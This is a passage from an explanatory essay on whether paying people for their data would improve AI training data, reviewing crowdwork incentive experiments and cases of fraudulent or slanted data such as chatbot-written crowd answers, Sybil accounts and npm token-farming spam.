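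But a company could claim the same relief by licensing an article it had already scraped, which would pay the author without improving the data. It would also want to choose experiments that made its licensed data look important. Vincent accepts that tracing capabilities to data will always be imperfect and says the scheme would fail if companies captured the auditors.

### Why one person's data sells for so little

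People who sold their data individually would each keep the whole price, which might solve the sharing problem, but that price may be very low. According to the monopsony argument, it would be low because of the buyers' power, but two properties of data could keep it low even if many buyers competed.

People's data overlaps. *Too Much Data* (2022), by Daron Acemoglu and colleagues, models a platform that buys data from users who resemble one another. When one user sells, the platform also learns something about the others.

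Suppose a company wants to predict what two sisters spend on groceries, and the correlation between their spending is 0.9. The first sister's records remove 81% (0.9 squared) of the company's uncertainty about the second. If the company would otherwise have paid $10 for the second sister's records, and it pays in proportion to the uncertainty they remove, it will now offer only $1.90. The second sister would also accept less. If she would originally have wanted $5 to give up her privacy, she would now settle for 95 cents, because her sister's records have already taken away 81% of it.

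Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that people can end up sharing too much data at too low a price, because sellers ignore what their data reveals about other people. This is a more precise version of the earlier worry that you might as well sell your data before someone similar does.

A low price is sometimes right, though, even if the goal is better data. If thousands of similar people have already answered a question, one more careful answer hardly changes what a model learns, so ΔV itself is tiny. A person with a rare disease or an uncommon dialect can supply information that other people's data lacks, and a market could pay more for it. Individual sales might therefore improve coverage and novelty even if they did little to encourage care. An equal dividend would lose that advantage, because it would pay the same for the thousandth similar answer as for the first unusual one.

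Overlap also helps explain how data can be worth a lot in total while each person's share seems worthless. If the two sisters' spending were perfectly correlated, the company could learn everything it wanted to know from either set of records. A rule that paid each sister for what her records added to the other's would then pay them both nothing. They could get a good price only by refusing to sell separately. This is an economic case for data unions, close to the California Data Dividends Working Group's reason for talking about "our data" instead of "my data".

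The price of data can be low because a dominant buyer holds it down (monopsony) or because many people have supplied the same information (overlap). Paying more should bring in worthwhile contributions in the first case, but mostly more of the same information in the second.

The other property is that many firms can use the same data at once. *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020), by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, models this property, and in the model society gains when data is widely used.

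Reuse can raise or lower what a contributor earns. Suppose a nurse spends $20 worth of time on a careful recording of a shift handover, and ten software companies would each pay $3 for a copy. Selling to all ten brings in $30, so the care is worthwhile. But if the first buyer can resell copies for 50 cents, the other nine have no reason to pay the nurse $3, and she won't recover her $20. Owning the recording would reward her care only if she could also stop buyers from reselling it.

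In Jones and Tonetti's model, letting consumers own their data comes close to the best possible outcome. Firms that own data may hoard it to keep it from their rivals, while consumers who own it have a reason to sell it to many firms. However, data in the model is a by-product of what people consume, so nobody can make it more carefully. The model therefore supports the view that ownership would put data to wider use, but it doesn't test whether ownership would make the data better.

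### Could a dividend buy goodwill?

People might still supply better data if a dividend convinced them they were getting a fair deal. Vincent thinks unclear rules are already discouraging contributions to open knowledge, partly because volunteers don't want their work to benefit private companies. The study of Wikidata editors described earlier offers some support for this view. A dividend that persuaded one experienced editor to stay could improve the data more than one that made ten casual editors slightly more careful. The formula leaves out this effect because it counts only the money returned to the contributor.

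A national dividend would less obviously have this effect. The editor would get the same payment as a neighbour who has never edited anything, and it would have no visible connection to either person's contributions. The policy page for *The AI Dividend* specifies a paper cheque for the first payment so that the public notices it, but noticing the payment would not necessarily lead people to check citations more carefully. Vincent's tax might work better with volunteers, because companies could reduce their tax bills by contributing to the commons they draw on. An editor would then see the benefit go to the project and not just to the general public.

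None of the five proposals is in force, so researchers have no recipients to study. They could still run an experiment by giving two randomly chosen groups of regular contributors the same amount of money and telling only one group that it was their share of AI companies' revenue. Any difference between the groups would then come from the sense of a fair deal, not the extra income. A third group with no payment would show whether the money itself mattered.

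The researchers would need to measure the accuracy and originality of later contributions, using graders who didn't know which group each person was in. They would also need to record who stopped contributing, because average quality could rise just because careless people had left. If people posted more often but their posts were no better, the dividend would have increased the amount of data without improving its quality. The study would also have to last beyond the first few payments, since gratitude may fade once people expect the money.

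If a government adopted a dividend, researchers might be able to use its rules as another test. If it paid only adults, they could compare people just under 18 with people just over 18, who are otherwise much alike. Changes in the size of the payment would be harder to interpret. Alaska's oil dividend, which Sanders's bill cites as a model, fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. If a national AI dividend fell as sharply, AI companies would probably be in trouble at the time, and people might change what they posted for many other reasons.

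## Does pay make contributors more careful?

Most of the direct evidence concerns commissioned data. Researchers hire people online for small jobs, vary their pay and grade the results. The findings look contradictory. *DialCrowd 2.0* (Huynh, Chiang and colleagues, 2022) lists some studies in which better pay brings better data, others in which quality rises with pay up to a point and then falls, and others in which quality doesn't change with pay.

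All of these studies test pay, not ownership. The workers sold a few minutes of effort, kept no rights over the results and had no say in how anyone used them. The findings therefore apply to only one part of the case for ownership. They don't show whether the rights to withhold data and to help decide its use would make people more careful.

### Three discouraging experiments

Most of the experiments took place on Mechanical Turk, where a buyer posts a task and a price, and a worker accepts the task and submits the result. If the buyer rejects the work, the worker earns nothing and gets a lower approval rating, which is the share of their submissions that buyers have accepted.

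In 2009 Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published two experiments in which workers earned a fixed sum for each task and could do as many as they liked. When the sum was higher, workers did more tasks but did them no better. Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising, because someone who is paid the same for a barely acceptable answer as for a good one earns more by finishing quickly and starting the next task.

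Mason and Watts had a different explanation, which was that better pay didn't leave workers feeling well paid. In a survey afterwards, workers tended to name a fair price above what they had received, and those who had received more named a higher price. The form of payment did matter, though. Paying for a completed quota produced better work, at a lower cost, than paying by the piece.

*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen financial, social and mixed incentive schemes. Most had little effect. The two that improved accuracy both tied a worker's pay to other workers' answers. One penalised workers who disagreed with the rest, and the other rewarded workers for predicting what the rest would say. Simple bonuses for correct answers had no clear effect, but they were worth only 3 cents on top of a base payment of 30 cents.

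Yin and colleagues tested whether the size of a bonus matters, using about 2,500 workers who each did one of two jobs. Some had three minutes to click a button that kept changing position, and earned a bonus for more than 400 clicks. Others looked for five differences between two pictures, and earned a bonus for finding them all. Everyone did their job twice, for 1 cent each time plus a possible bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents. When the bonus was the same in both rounds, its size made no detectable difference to the quality of the work or to the time people spent on the pictures.

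Changing the bonus between rounds did affect performance. People whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 found 0.76 fewer differences (out of five) in the second round than people who stayed on 32 cents, after adjusting for first-round performance. People whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 gained 0.30 compared with those who stayed on 4. Workers seem to have judged each offer against the previous one. If royalties for data worked the same way, contributors would soon get used to a generous rate and take less care when it fell.

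### Twenty planted typos

In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) studied when bonuses for good work succeed. They asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Everyone accepted the job for $0.50 before learning of any further terms.

A third of the workers heard nothing about a bonus. Another third got an extra $1 whatever they did, and the rest could earn $1 by finding 75% of the typos that other workers found. The researchers also told half of each group that finding a single typo would be enough to earn the 50-cent base pay. The first typo came within the first three lines, so these workers were practically certain to earn it.

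| Terms | Typos found, compared with $0.50 and no bonus | Average pay |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 guaranteed, no bonus | 1.5 fewer | $0.50 |
| $0.50 plus $1 for everyone | 1.3 more | $1.50 |
| $0.50 plus $1 for finding 75% | 1.3 more | $0.97 |

The bonus for quality and higher pay for everyone both improved the work. The bonus cost less because fewer than half of the workers earned it. The buyer paid about 36 cents for each extra typo found with the bonus, compared with 77 cents when everyone was paid more.

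These are modest gains for the money, since 1.3 typos is 6.5% of the 20. A buyer could have hired three proofreaders at $0.50 for the price of one at $1.50 and combined their corrections, which might have caught more typos. The estimates are also imprecise, because both results only just passed the usual test of statistical significance.

The guarantee is the most informative part of the experiment. It took no money away from anyone, yet people found fewer typos. Ho and colleagues conclude that ordinary workers on Mechanical Turk already feel that their pay depends on quality, because they fear rejection and don't know how good their work has to be. In the researchers' model, a worker chooses the quality q that maximises

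p × Pr(base | q) + b × Pr(bonus | q) − c(q).

Here p is the base pay, b is the bonus, and c(q) is the worker's cost of producing work of quality q. The two probabilities are the worker's own guesses of how likely each payment is.

Suppose a worker will make the extra effort to read carefully only if it raises her expected pay by at least 25 cents. She thinks careless work has an 80% chance of approval and careful work is certain to be approved. If the buyer pays $0.50 for approved work, care adds only 10 cents to her expected pay, so she skims. At $1.50, care adds 30 cents, so she reads carefully, even without a bonus for quality. If the buyer pays whether or not the work is approved, care adds nothing at either price. A $1 bonus for quality gives her a separate reason to read carefully, because if care raises her chance of earning it from 20% to 60%, it adds 40 cents to her expected pay.

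In this model, more money makes people more careful only if they could lose it by being careless. A flat data dividend would be paid regardless, so raising it wouldn't make them more careful. For commissioned work, a secure right to payment would be fairer to workers, who can now lose their pay through an arbitrary rejection, but the model suggests it could also make them less careful unless something else rewarded care.

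Ho and colleagues then varied the bonus and the target. A 5-cent bonus did little. Between no bonus and $1, each extra dollar was associated with about 1.4 more typos found, but most of the gain came before the bonus reached $1. Asking people to find every typo that the others had found didn't clearly help, perhaps because some gave up.

The wording of the target mattered more than its level. Some workers had to find five typos to earn the bonus, and others had to find 25% of the typos that other workers found. The article had 20 typos, so the two targets were practically the same, but the second group found 1.9 more. They didn't know how many typos there were and may have aimed high to be safe. A buyer who publishes an exact standard may therefore get work that only just meets it.

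The results held up in a second job, in which 800 workers were offered 20 pairs of pictures and had to say whether the two pictures in each pair were identical. People on a flat $1.50 did better than people on a flat $0.50, and people on $0.50 with a possible $1 for quality did best. An unexpected $1 worked no better than the same money announced in advance, so gratitude for a surprise doesn't explain the improvement.

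### When trying harder doesn't help

Bonuses didn't improve performance on every job. Ho and colleagues asked 220 people to copy out handwritten text and 400 people to transcribe short recordings of heavily accented speech. In both jobs, people who could earn a $1 bonus for accuracy did about as well as people who couldn't.

Workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the handwritten words right, which left little room for improvement. The figure for recordings was only 75.4%, but people seem to have reached the limit of what they could make out. Replaying a recording may not help someone who can't understand the speaker's accent.

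The researchers suggest that a simple way to predict whether a bonus will help is to run a small trial at a flat rate and see whether people who spend longer do better work. Each extra minute was associated with 0.42 more typos found in one job and 0.17 more correct answers about pictures in another. Time and quality had no clear relationship in the other two jobs. These are only correlations from four jobs, and conscientious people may be both slower and more accurate. But the results agree with much older evidence. Ho and colleagues cite Camerer and Hogarth, who reviewed 74 papers on laboratory experiments and found that pay for performance improved average results in tasks where effort helps, such as recalling items or clerical coding.

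Most of the disagreement between the experiments can now be explained. Shaw, Horton and Chen's 3-cent bonus was probably too small to motivate extra effort. Yin and colleagues had no group without a bonus, and even their smallest bonus was four times the base pay, so it may already have led people to make most of the effort they were willing to make. Ho and colleagues think Mason and Watts's instructions made the task clear to workers, who therefore had little fear of rejection through which higher pay could make them more careful. The freedom to do more tasks probably mattered too. Ho's proofreaders had one article each, so they couldn't earn more by rushing on to another.

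That last difference matters when designing a data market, because a person who can sell as many reviews or labels as they like is more like Mason and Watts's workers than Ho's.

These experiments provide little evidence about whether better pay attracts better people. The proofreaders had all accepted a 50-cent job before they heard about the extra dollar. This is good practice because it keeps the groups alike, but it means the bonus couldn't affect who took the job, which is the effect Posner expects with his softball players. For the accented recordings, a buyer might have gained more by using the bonus money to recruit people who knew the accents.

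Workers and buyers rate each other, and Huynh and colleagues, who designed the toolkit, argue that a poor rating drives better workers away from a buyer. They looked at a week of language tasks in August 2021 and found that 44% of those with pay reviews paid less than $7.25 an hour, the US federal minimum wage. They recommend paying at least $15 an hour. Their argument is plausible, but they recorded only what buyers paid, not whether better-paid tasks produced better data.

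### Paying for corrections on Weibo

Workers on Mechanical Turk come for the money, but users of the Chinese social network Weibo were already correcting misleading posts for free when the company began to pay them. Weibo reviews these corrections, called annotations, before displaying them under the posts. Since 7 May 2025, it has offered CNY 5–50 (roughly $0.70 to $7) for approved annotations, for up to three a day per account. Annotations resemble the published writing that developers train on, though they aren't commissioned training data.

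In *When Platforms Pay Users to Correct Misinformation*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2026) fitted a statistical model to data from the 90 days before payments began and used it to project what would have happened over the next 90 days without payments. They used a small language model to score each annotation from 1 to 5 on relevance, evidence, objectivity, helpfulness and fluency, then averaged the five scores.

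| Daily average | Before | After | Projected without payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active contributors | 12.4 | 37.7 | 22.1 |
| Annotations | 17.0 | 76.6 | 32.0 |
| Quality score | 3.27 | 3.52 | 3.52 |

There were 70.9% more active contributors than projected, and 139.5% more annotations. Each active contributor also wrote more, about two annotations a day instead of 1.4. The increase in contributors was largest at the start and then faded. Quality was almost exactly what the model had projected.

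This looks like Mason and Watts's result on a much larger scale, but the evidence on quality is weaker than the evidence on numbers. The quality score rose by a quarter of a point. Lin and colleagues find no effect because the score was already rising before May, and their model assumes it would have kept rising at the same rate. If the improvement would otherwise have levelled off, the payments might have caused some of the rise. The researchers couldn't check this because they had no similar group of unpaid contributors. Their margin of error was also about 0.24 points either way, nearly as large as the rise.

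The language model that scored the annotations matched the human score on 83% of 150 test annotations, but it did much worse on rare scores. Most of the human scores were high, so the model was least reliable at spotting the bad annotations that an influx of careless newcomers would produce.

The sample is also partial. The researchers collected annotations through a hashtag and similar markers, which gave them 17 a day for the months before Weibo announced the payments. Weibo said at the time of the announcement that it was receiving about 200 a day. The researchers also couldn't see who had been paid. And an average can hide opposite changes, for example if experienced contributors improved while newcomers did worse.

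Even if quality really stayed the same, the payment rules might be the reason. Weibo pays only for the first approved annotation on a post, so a contributor who spends an extra hour checking sources may lose the money to someone faster. Contributors also struggled to predict what Weibo would approve. One of the 15 the researchers interviewed compared submitting an annotation to "buying a lottery ticket". In Ho's model, fear of rejection makes people careful only if they believe care improves their chances, and many of Weibo's contributors didn't know what would improve theirs.

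### When pay displaces goodwill

Paying volunteers also risks crowding out, in which pay displaces the wish to do something for its own sake. A Wikipedia editor who checks dates out of pride might stop if each check earned a cent, because the work would start to feel like a very badly paid job.

The best-known evidence comes from *Pay Enough or Don't Pay at All* (2000), in which the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini gave students 50 questions from IQ tests. As Ho and colleagues summarise the results, students did better with a sizeable bonus for correct answers than with no bonus, and worst with a very small one.

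Psychologists disagree about whether a loss of motivation explains this. Ho's model produces this result only if payment changes c(q), the personal burden of doing good work. If someone enjoys a task or takes pride in it, c(q) can be low or even negative, and a tiny payment might raise it by spoiling the enjoyment. Ho's 5-cent bonus had little effect in either direction, but the participants were proofreading strangers' articles for 50 cents and probably didn't enjoy the work much to begin with.

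Blood donation is a useful comparison because blood quality depends partly on the donor's honesty. In *The Gift Relationship* (1970), the social researcher Richard Titmuss argued that paying for blood would drive away volunteers and attract people with a reason to hide their illnesses. A Swedish experiment by Carl Mellström and Magnus Johannesson (2008) partly supported him. An offer of about $7 cut the share of women willing to become donors by almost half, though it had no significant effect on men. When people could give the $7 to charity instead, the drop among women disappeared.

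Later research has mostly not found the harm that Titmuss predicted. In 2012 Nicola Lacetera, Mario Macis and Robert Slonim reported on nearly 14,000 American Red Cross blood drives and a field experiment. Rewards brought in more blood without raising the share of donors who were ineligible to give, though many of the extra donors had switched from nearby drives that offered no reward. A 2013 review by Claudia Niza and colleagues pooled the available studies and found no clear effect of financial incentives on whether people donated.

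Crowding out can happen, but it isn't certain. Very small payments seem the most likely to cause it, and most people's data would earn very little. The blood drives also show why it matters where new contributors come from. A site that pays for reviews might look like a success only because it has drawn careful reviewers away from a free site, which would leave the total supply of good reviews unchanged.

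### Rating AI answers

Choosing the better of two chatbot replies is often a matter of taste, unlike proofreading, which has right answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why care is hard to reward in this kind of work. The buyer has no list of planted mistakes to check for, and the finished model's performance is little help because it is known only later and depends on many raters' work.

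In one model, a rater either reads an item properly or flips a coin. Suppose 60% of careful readers would prefer the first of two replies. A careful rater will pick it 60% of the time and a coin-flipper 50%. Even if the buyer knows the 60% figure, they need about a hundred such items to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence, so a bonus based on ten items would depend mostly on luck.

One solution is to hide questions with near-certain answers among the rest and base the bonus on how raters answer them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tried this with 90 raters on Prolific, a site that recruits people for paid studies. Some raters got realistic hidden questions, and others got obvious attention checks such as "Please select the first option". Raters who passed all their checks were more accurate on the remaining questions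 than raters who failed any, and the gap was larger among those who got the realistic questions.

The researchers suggest that realistic questions influence people's behavior more. But the gap could also have been larger because those questions make it easier to identify people who were careless anyway. The experiment compared two kinds of check rather than comparing a bonus with no bonus, so it doesn't show that the money made anyone more careful.

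It also becomes more expensive to motivate people to check an AI's work as the AI improves. Suppose a worker reviews an AI system's answers and earns a fixed sum for each one that is correct in the end. Checking an answer takes 5 cents' worth of effort and catches half of the errors. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises the chance of a correct answer by 10 percentage points, so the worker needs at least $0.50 per correct answer for checking to be worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, checking adds only half a percentage point, and the worker needs $10. A worker who approved everything unread would still collect that $10 on 99% of the answers.

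*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a general version of this result. Under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost of keeping people attentive grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) proposes a bonus for correct answers that people reach independently, with no bonus on items where the AI is confident. That would focus the money where human care is most likely to matter, but only if the AI's confidence is a good predictor of whether it is right.

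The older experiments may also be a poor guide to how people would respond today, because a worker could now have a chatbot find 20 typos in seconds and collect the bonus without reading the article. None of the experiments described here paid close to the $400 an hour that recruiters now offer lawyers. Under Ho's model, such pay could make people careful even without a bonus, because losing the job would cost a lawyer a lot of money. But this works only if someone reads the lawyer's grades closely enough to notice carelessness, and a person qualified to do that may also cost $400 an hour.

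## Does pay bring in dishonest data?

Higher pay could reduce carelessness but increase deception, because pay high enough to get honest people to read closely also attracts people who would rather fake the job. A proofreader who skims an article and misses half the typos is careless, while one who hands in a chatbot's corrections as their own misleads the buyer about who did the work, even if the corrections are accurate.

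They can fake it in several ways, which affect the data differently.

| Type of gaming | What the cheat gains | What it does to the data | How it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler, such as gibberish or random clicks | Pay without effort | Adds errors and noise | Impossible speed, wrong answers to easy test questions |
| Machine-written answers sold as human | Saved time | Replaces people's views with a model's and reduces variety | Speed, stock phrasing, leftover formatting |
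| Copies | Several payments for one piece of work | Adds nothing new and gives one item too much weight | Matching text or files |
| False identities | More work, better rates or extra votes | Misstates who contributed | Shared payment details, disguised locations |
| Staged behaviour | More paid events | Records events that happened only for the money | Unusual length or regularity, totals just below a payment cap |
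| Slanted data | Influence over what a model says | Distorts the overall picture, even if each item is true | Disagreement with independent sources |

People often combine these. One person might run twenty accounts and have a chatbot write the answers for all of them.

### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Scale AI hires freelancers to write, label and grade material for AI developers. Its "Bulba Experts" programme, which helped train Google's AI systems, was supposed to use specialists in the relevant fields. But Landymore's *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, which summarises an investigation by Inc. magazine, reports that internal documents covering March 2023 to April 2024 describe a flood of spam, including gibberish, false information and reasoning written by GPT models.

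Former contractors told Inc. that many of the spammers still got paid, because reviewers couldn't catch them all. One former manager recalled the company sending 800 spammers to a single team. The manager also said nobody checked whether contributors had the degrees clients asked for. Some people who lost their accounts came back using a VPN, which hides a user's location.

Scale AI disputes the story and says it removed spam before it reached customers. If that's true, the spam mainly wasted money and reviewers' time. Landymore doesn't give the total number of contributors, so we can't convert the 800 into a rate.

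Pay alone doesn't explain what happened. People in the proofreading experiments seemed to take care partly because they feared their work would be rejected, whereas contributors to Bulba Experts could reasonably expect to get away with submitting nonsense.

Scale AI's response to fraud could also have harmed the data. In memos, it told staff to turn away or remove contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya and Venezuela. Such a ban excludes honest specialists along with cheats, which can narrow a dataset's coverage even when the buyer keeps bad work out. Cheats can also get around the ban by using a VPN to hide their location.

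### Answers from a chatbot

Researchers began measuring crowd workers' use of chatbots in 2023, within months of ChatGPT's release. That July, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues paid more than 160 people on Prolific £9 an hour to summarise medical abstracts (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). Using a classifier trained on older human summaries and on chatbot summaries, they estimated that a chatbot had written about a third of the new ones.

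They then divided 720 workers among nine sets of conditions. With no restrictions, the estimated share of machine-written summaries was 27.6%. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers told people not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy the text. Politely asking people to use their own words made little difference.

The suspected chatbot summaries kept 40% of the keywords that carried the abstract's essential information, compared with 31% for the human summaries, so a bonus for keeping keywords would have favoured the workers suspected of cheating. But the suspected chatbot summaries were also much more alike. They might have satisfied a buyer who wanted accurate summaries, while one who wanted to know how people summarise would have learned how ChatGPT does it instead.

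Later estimates are similar. Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025), in *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, compared answers to four surveys from 2021 with answers to three from July 2023 to June 2024. Their best detector flagged an average of 6% of the earlier answers, which must have been false alarms because ChatGPT didn't exist yet, and 31% of the later ones. If the false alarm rate stayed the same and the detector caught every machine-written answer, about 26% of the later answers would be machine-written.

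That figure is rough. The detector flagged 49% of answers in one of the later surveys and only 18% in another. Some other detectors flagged over 40% of the answers from 2021, so a buyer who relied on them would have accused many honest people.

The most recent survey of researchers, *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), questioned 155 of them between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed chatbot use. This share of researchers can't be compared directly with the shares of answers in the earlier studies. It also probably understates how many researchers received chatbot-written answers, since some never looked. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% had noticed chatbot use.

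The 44 identified suspect answers mainly by their style and unusual speed. More than half threw these answers out, but 14% kept them without special treatment. A model trained on those datasets would learn from machine-written text labelled as human. About 39% rejected workers' submissions, which is harsh when the evidence is as weak as a fluent writing style.

Velutharambath and colleagues also cite research in which 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions. Self-reports may understate AI use. In the 2023 experiment, only 11 of the 31 people who left strong signs of chatbot use, such as text pasted from ChatGPT's web page, admitted it.

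AI developers have the same problem with their own contractors. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reported in September that several people had lost jobs training OpenAI's models because they used AI to do the work. The agencies involved manage more than 10,000 contractors and audit their work for such shortcuts, according to *OpenAI Hires AI Trainers, Then Fires Them for Using AI* (Tech Times UK, 2026). Chatbot answers from contractors are worth very little to OpenAI because it can generate them itself for almost nothing.

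None of these studies compared paid with unpaid contributors, so we can't tell from them how much of the chatbot use was due to money. Some of it was just for convenience. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of the survey about AI use, though nobody had asked them not to.

### Borrowed names and Sybil attacks

Platforms that hire people to train AI often pay more in rich countries than in poor ones. This has created a black market in accounts. Someone in Kenya can buy or rent an account registered to a person in Spain or Canada, disguise their location, and split the higher wage with the account's owner. AlgorithmWatch investigated this market for *Scams and Shadow Workers* by posing as buyers and sellers. Most of the trade it found involved Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI.

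One seller said he prepared ten false accounts a day. Another man, who managed a team of workers, complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts. The investigators couldn't check these claims, and dishonest sellers have reasons to exaggerate. One seller offered the investigators an account for $70, took $100 and then demanded another $50 without handing anything over. Outlier said it verifies every contributor's identity and shuts down fraudulent accounts.

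Work from a borrowed account can still be good. One Kenyan worker told AlgorithmWatch that people who submit poor work get suspended, so he had good reason to solve the maths problems correctly. But if a developer wants to know which of two answers sounds more natural to Italians, a Kenyan using an Italian's account can only guess. Borrowed accounts mostly harm the data's coverage, and the developer may not find out until the model does badly in Italy.

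A Sybil attack is when one person poses as many contributors. It can defeat checks that work well against a single cheat. Suppose a buyer accepts a label if three workers agree on it. Someone who controls all three accounts can give the same wrong answer three times and make it look like independent confirmation. (Some payment rules that compare contributors with one another try to guard against this kind of coordination.)

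Sybil attacks also threaten equal payments, which otherwise discourage junk data. If a pool's 1,000 members share $10,000 equally, each gets $10. If one of them adds 100 invented members, that person collects 101 of 1,100 shares, or about $918, while each honest member gets $9.09. The cheat doesn't need to upload any data. A national data dividend would need to check identities for the same reason, and a member-run pool would need to do so to protect its votes as well as its money.

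### The tea project's fake packages

The tea project set out to reward people who write open-source software, which anyone may read and reuse. Programmers share much of this code as packages on public registries, such as npm for JavaScript. The project scored each package partly by how many others depended on it to run, using a version of PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages. A higher score would earn the package's owner more of the project's cryptocurrency tokens.

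The number of packages that depend on a package is a sensible sign of its usefulness as long as nobody gets paid for it. But the tokens gave people a reason to publish one worthless package and use a script to publish thousands more that depended on it. In *Exploring the Susceptibility to Fraud of Monetary Incentive Mechanisms*, Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025) identified 71,710 packages from this kind of Sybil attack, about 2% of all packages listed on npm. They checked 100 of these by hand and found none that had been wrongly identified. Of those 100, 26 were starter templates that a standard tool generates automatically, 15 contained no JavaScript and 10 were copies of other packages.

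All this happened before the tokens had any cash value, so the hope of payment was enough to prompt it. Other opportunists sent popular projects hundreds of requests to add a file naming the sender as the maintainer, rather than making packages of their own. The file would have entitled them to the rewards for someone else's work.

Counts of the spam differ because researchers looked at different periods and used different methods. DevClass' *Npm overflowing with Tea spam* reports figures from the security company Phylum, which found that between 613,000 and 667,000 of the more than 890,000 new npm packages in six months of the early rush were tea spam. Another company, Endor Labs, later traced 43,000 packages to at least 11 accounts. Those packages had been on npm for almost two years, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of fake packages flood npm registry in major attack*.

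By 12 November 2025, Amazon's researchers had found more than 150,000 packages, ten times the number a security company had reported in April 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon Inspector detects over 150,000 malicious packages linked to token farming campaign*. The packages contained files linking them to cryptocurrency wallets, so the publishers were almost certainly trying to earn cryptocurrency. According to the security site OpenSourceMalware, one script published a new package every seven seconds, which is more than 12,000 a day.

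The spam also damaged a sample that security researchers often use to represent trustworthy software, the 1,000 packages with the most dependents. Swierzy and colleagues found that 532 of the top 1,000 were probably fake when they counted only direct dependents, but none were fake when they also counted indirect ones. This suggests that a buyer can still filter out much of this spam with a better measure. But an AI developer who used direct dependents to choose good code would have picked a lot of junk.

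These fakes are the best evidence here that payment can create dishonest data. They are also unusually easy to make. A short script can produce a thousand fake packages, but for now it takes considerably more work to fake as many recordings of a rare dialect.

### Phone calls at 30 cents a minute

Neon, an app launched in September 2025, pays people to record their phone calls and sells the recordings to AI companies. It offered 15 cents a minute, or 30 cents if both people on the call used the app, up to $30 a day, according to Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025). The rate didn't depend on what people said, so filler earned as much as real conversation.

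Paying by the minute gives people a reason to stage conversations. Malwarebytes quotes one commenter who thought that two friends could discuss "pretend situations" for an hour a day and make $900 a month. At 30 cents a minute, an hour a day would actually earn $540 over 30 days. To earn $900, they would have to talk for 100 minutes a day, which would reach the daily cap.

There is better evidence that some users responded differently, by secretly recording real-world conversations to earn money through the app. TechCrunch journalists found a security flaw that let them read and hear other people's calls. TechRadar's *This viral app paid users to sell their private phone calls* says they found lengthy calls that seemed to be secret recordings of this kind. 9to5Mac's *Neon app to sell your audio calls says it will return* gives the same account, also based on TechCrunch's reporting. Neither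 article gives the number of users who did this.

The secret recordings may be more useful for training than the pretend conversations, because people who don't know about the microphone talk naturally, whereas two friends trying to fill 100 minutes may repeat themselves. The secret recordings are still dishonest, because the app presents them as calls between people who know they are being recorded, and the buyer may face legal trouble for using them. Buyers therefore shouldn't judge data only by how well a model trained on it performs.

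Neon shut down after the flaw became known. It relaunched in early November and had $25 million in funding by March 2026, according to *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money?* (Aiello, 2026).

### Contributors who care what the model says

The cheats described so far want money, and most don't care what a model learns from their data. Someone who earns $20 for labelling hotel reviews has no reason to favour one hotel, but a hotel owner might supply biased reviews for free to promote their own.

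Such an owner could mislead a model without lying. Out of 200 reviews, the hotel could license the 120 that praise it and withhold the 80 that mention the noise. Every licensed review would be accurate and come from a real guest, but a model trained on them would recommend the hotel too readily. A political group could do much the same with speeches, or a drug company with trial reports. Checking items one at a time won't reveal the omission, so a buyer would have to compare the collection with independent sources or ask what the owner left out.

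People can slant unpaid data too, so payment isn't the cause. Ownership could make slanting easier, because owners who can withhold data can choose which parts of it a model is trained on. Ownership could also help expose slanting if sellers had to declare their interests and buyers recorded where each item came from. The danger depends on how many other sources a developer has. For example, slanted data from one hotel matters little if the model is also trained on data from a thousand independent travellers, but a lot if the hotel is the only source.

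### When a lasting stake deters cheating

Unpaid data can be dishonest too. *It's the worst quality results on Google I've seen* (Confino, 2024) reports that by January 2024 one web search executive was blaming AI-enabled spam and pages designed to exploit search rankings for the worst Google results of her 14-year career. People make such pages to attract visitors and sales, not to earn a fee for training data, but a developer that crawls the web collects them anyway.

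When Weibo began paying for corrections to misleading posts, people wrote far more of them, and researchers detected no fall in average quality. Weibo reviewed each correction before paying, whereas the tea project scored packages automatically. That difference in checking probably matters more than whether people were paid.

Supporters of ownership can go further and argue that owners would have more to lose by cheating than people hired for a single job. Someone who expects years of income from their data might not risk it to save an hour's work. In a simple version of this argument, cheating doesn't pay if

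e < d × L.

Here e is what the contributor saves by faking one batch of data, d is the chance that the buyer catches the fake, and L is what the contributor then loses.

Suppose a translator could save $10 by using a chatbot, but the buyer would catch her 5% of the time and she would then lose her account. If the account is worth $2,000 more to her than her next-best source of income, cheating would cost her $100 on average, so she is better off doing the work herself. Cheating would break even if the chance of detection fell to 0.5%.

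Now suppose she could buy a new account for $70, the price the seller first quoted to AlgorithmWatch. Losing her old account would cost her only $70, and cheating would cost her $3.50 on average, so she would gain by using the chatbot. A lasting stake therefore deters cheating only if people can't easily return under another name. Sellers of false accounts also do damage beyond the bad work they pass on themselves, because they make every other account cheaper to lose.

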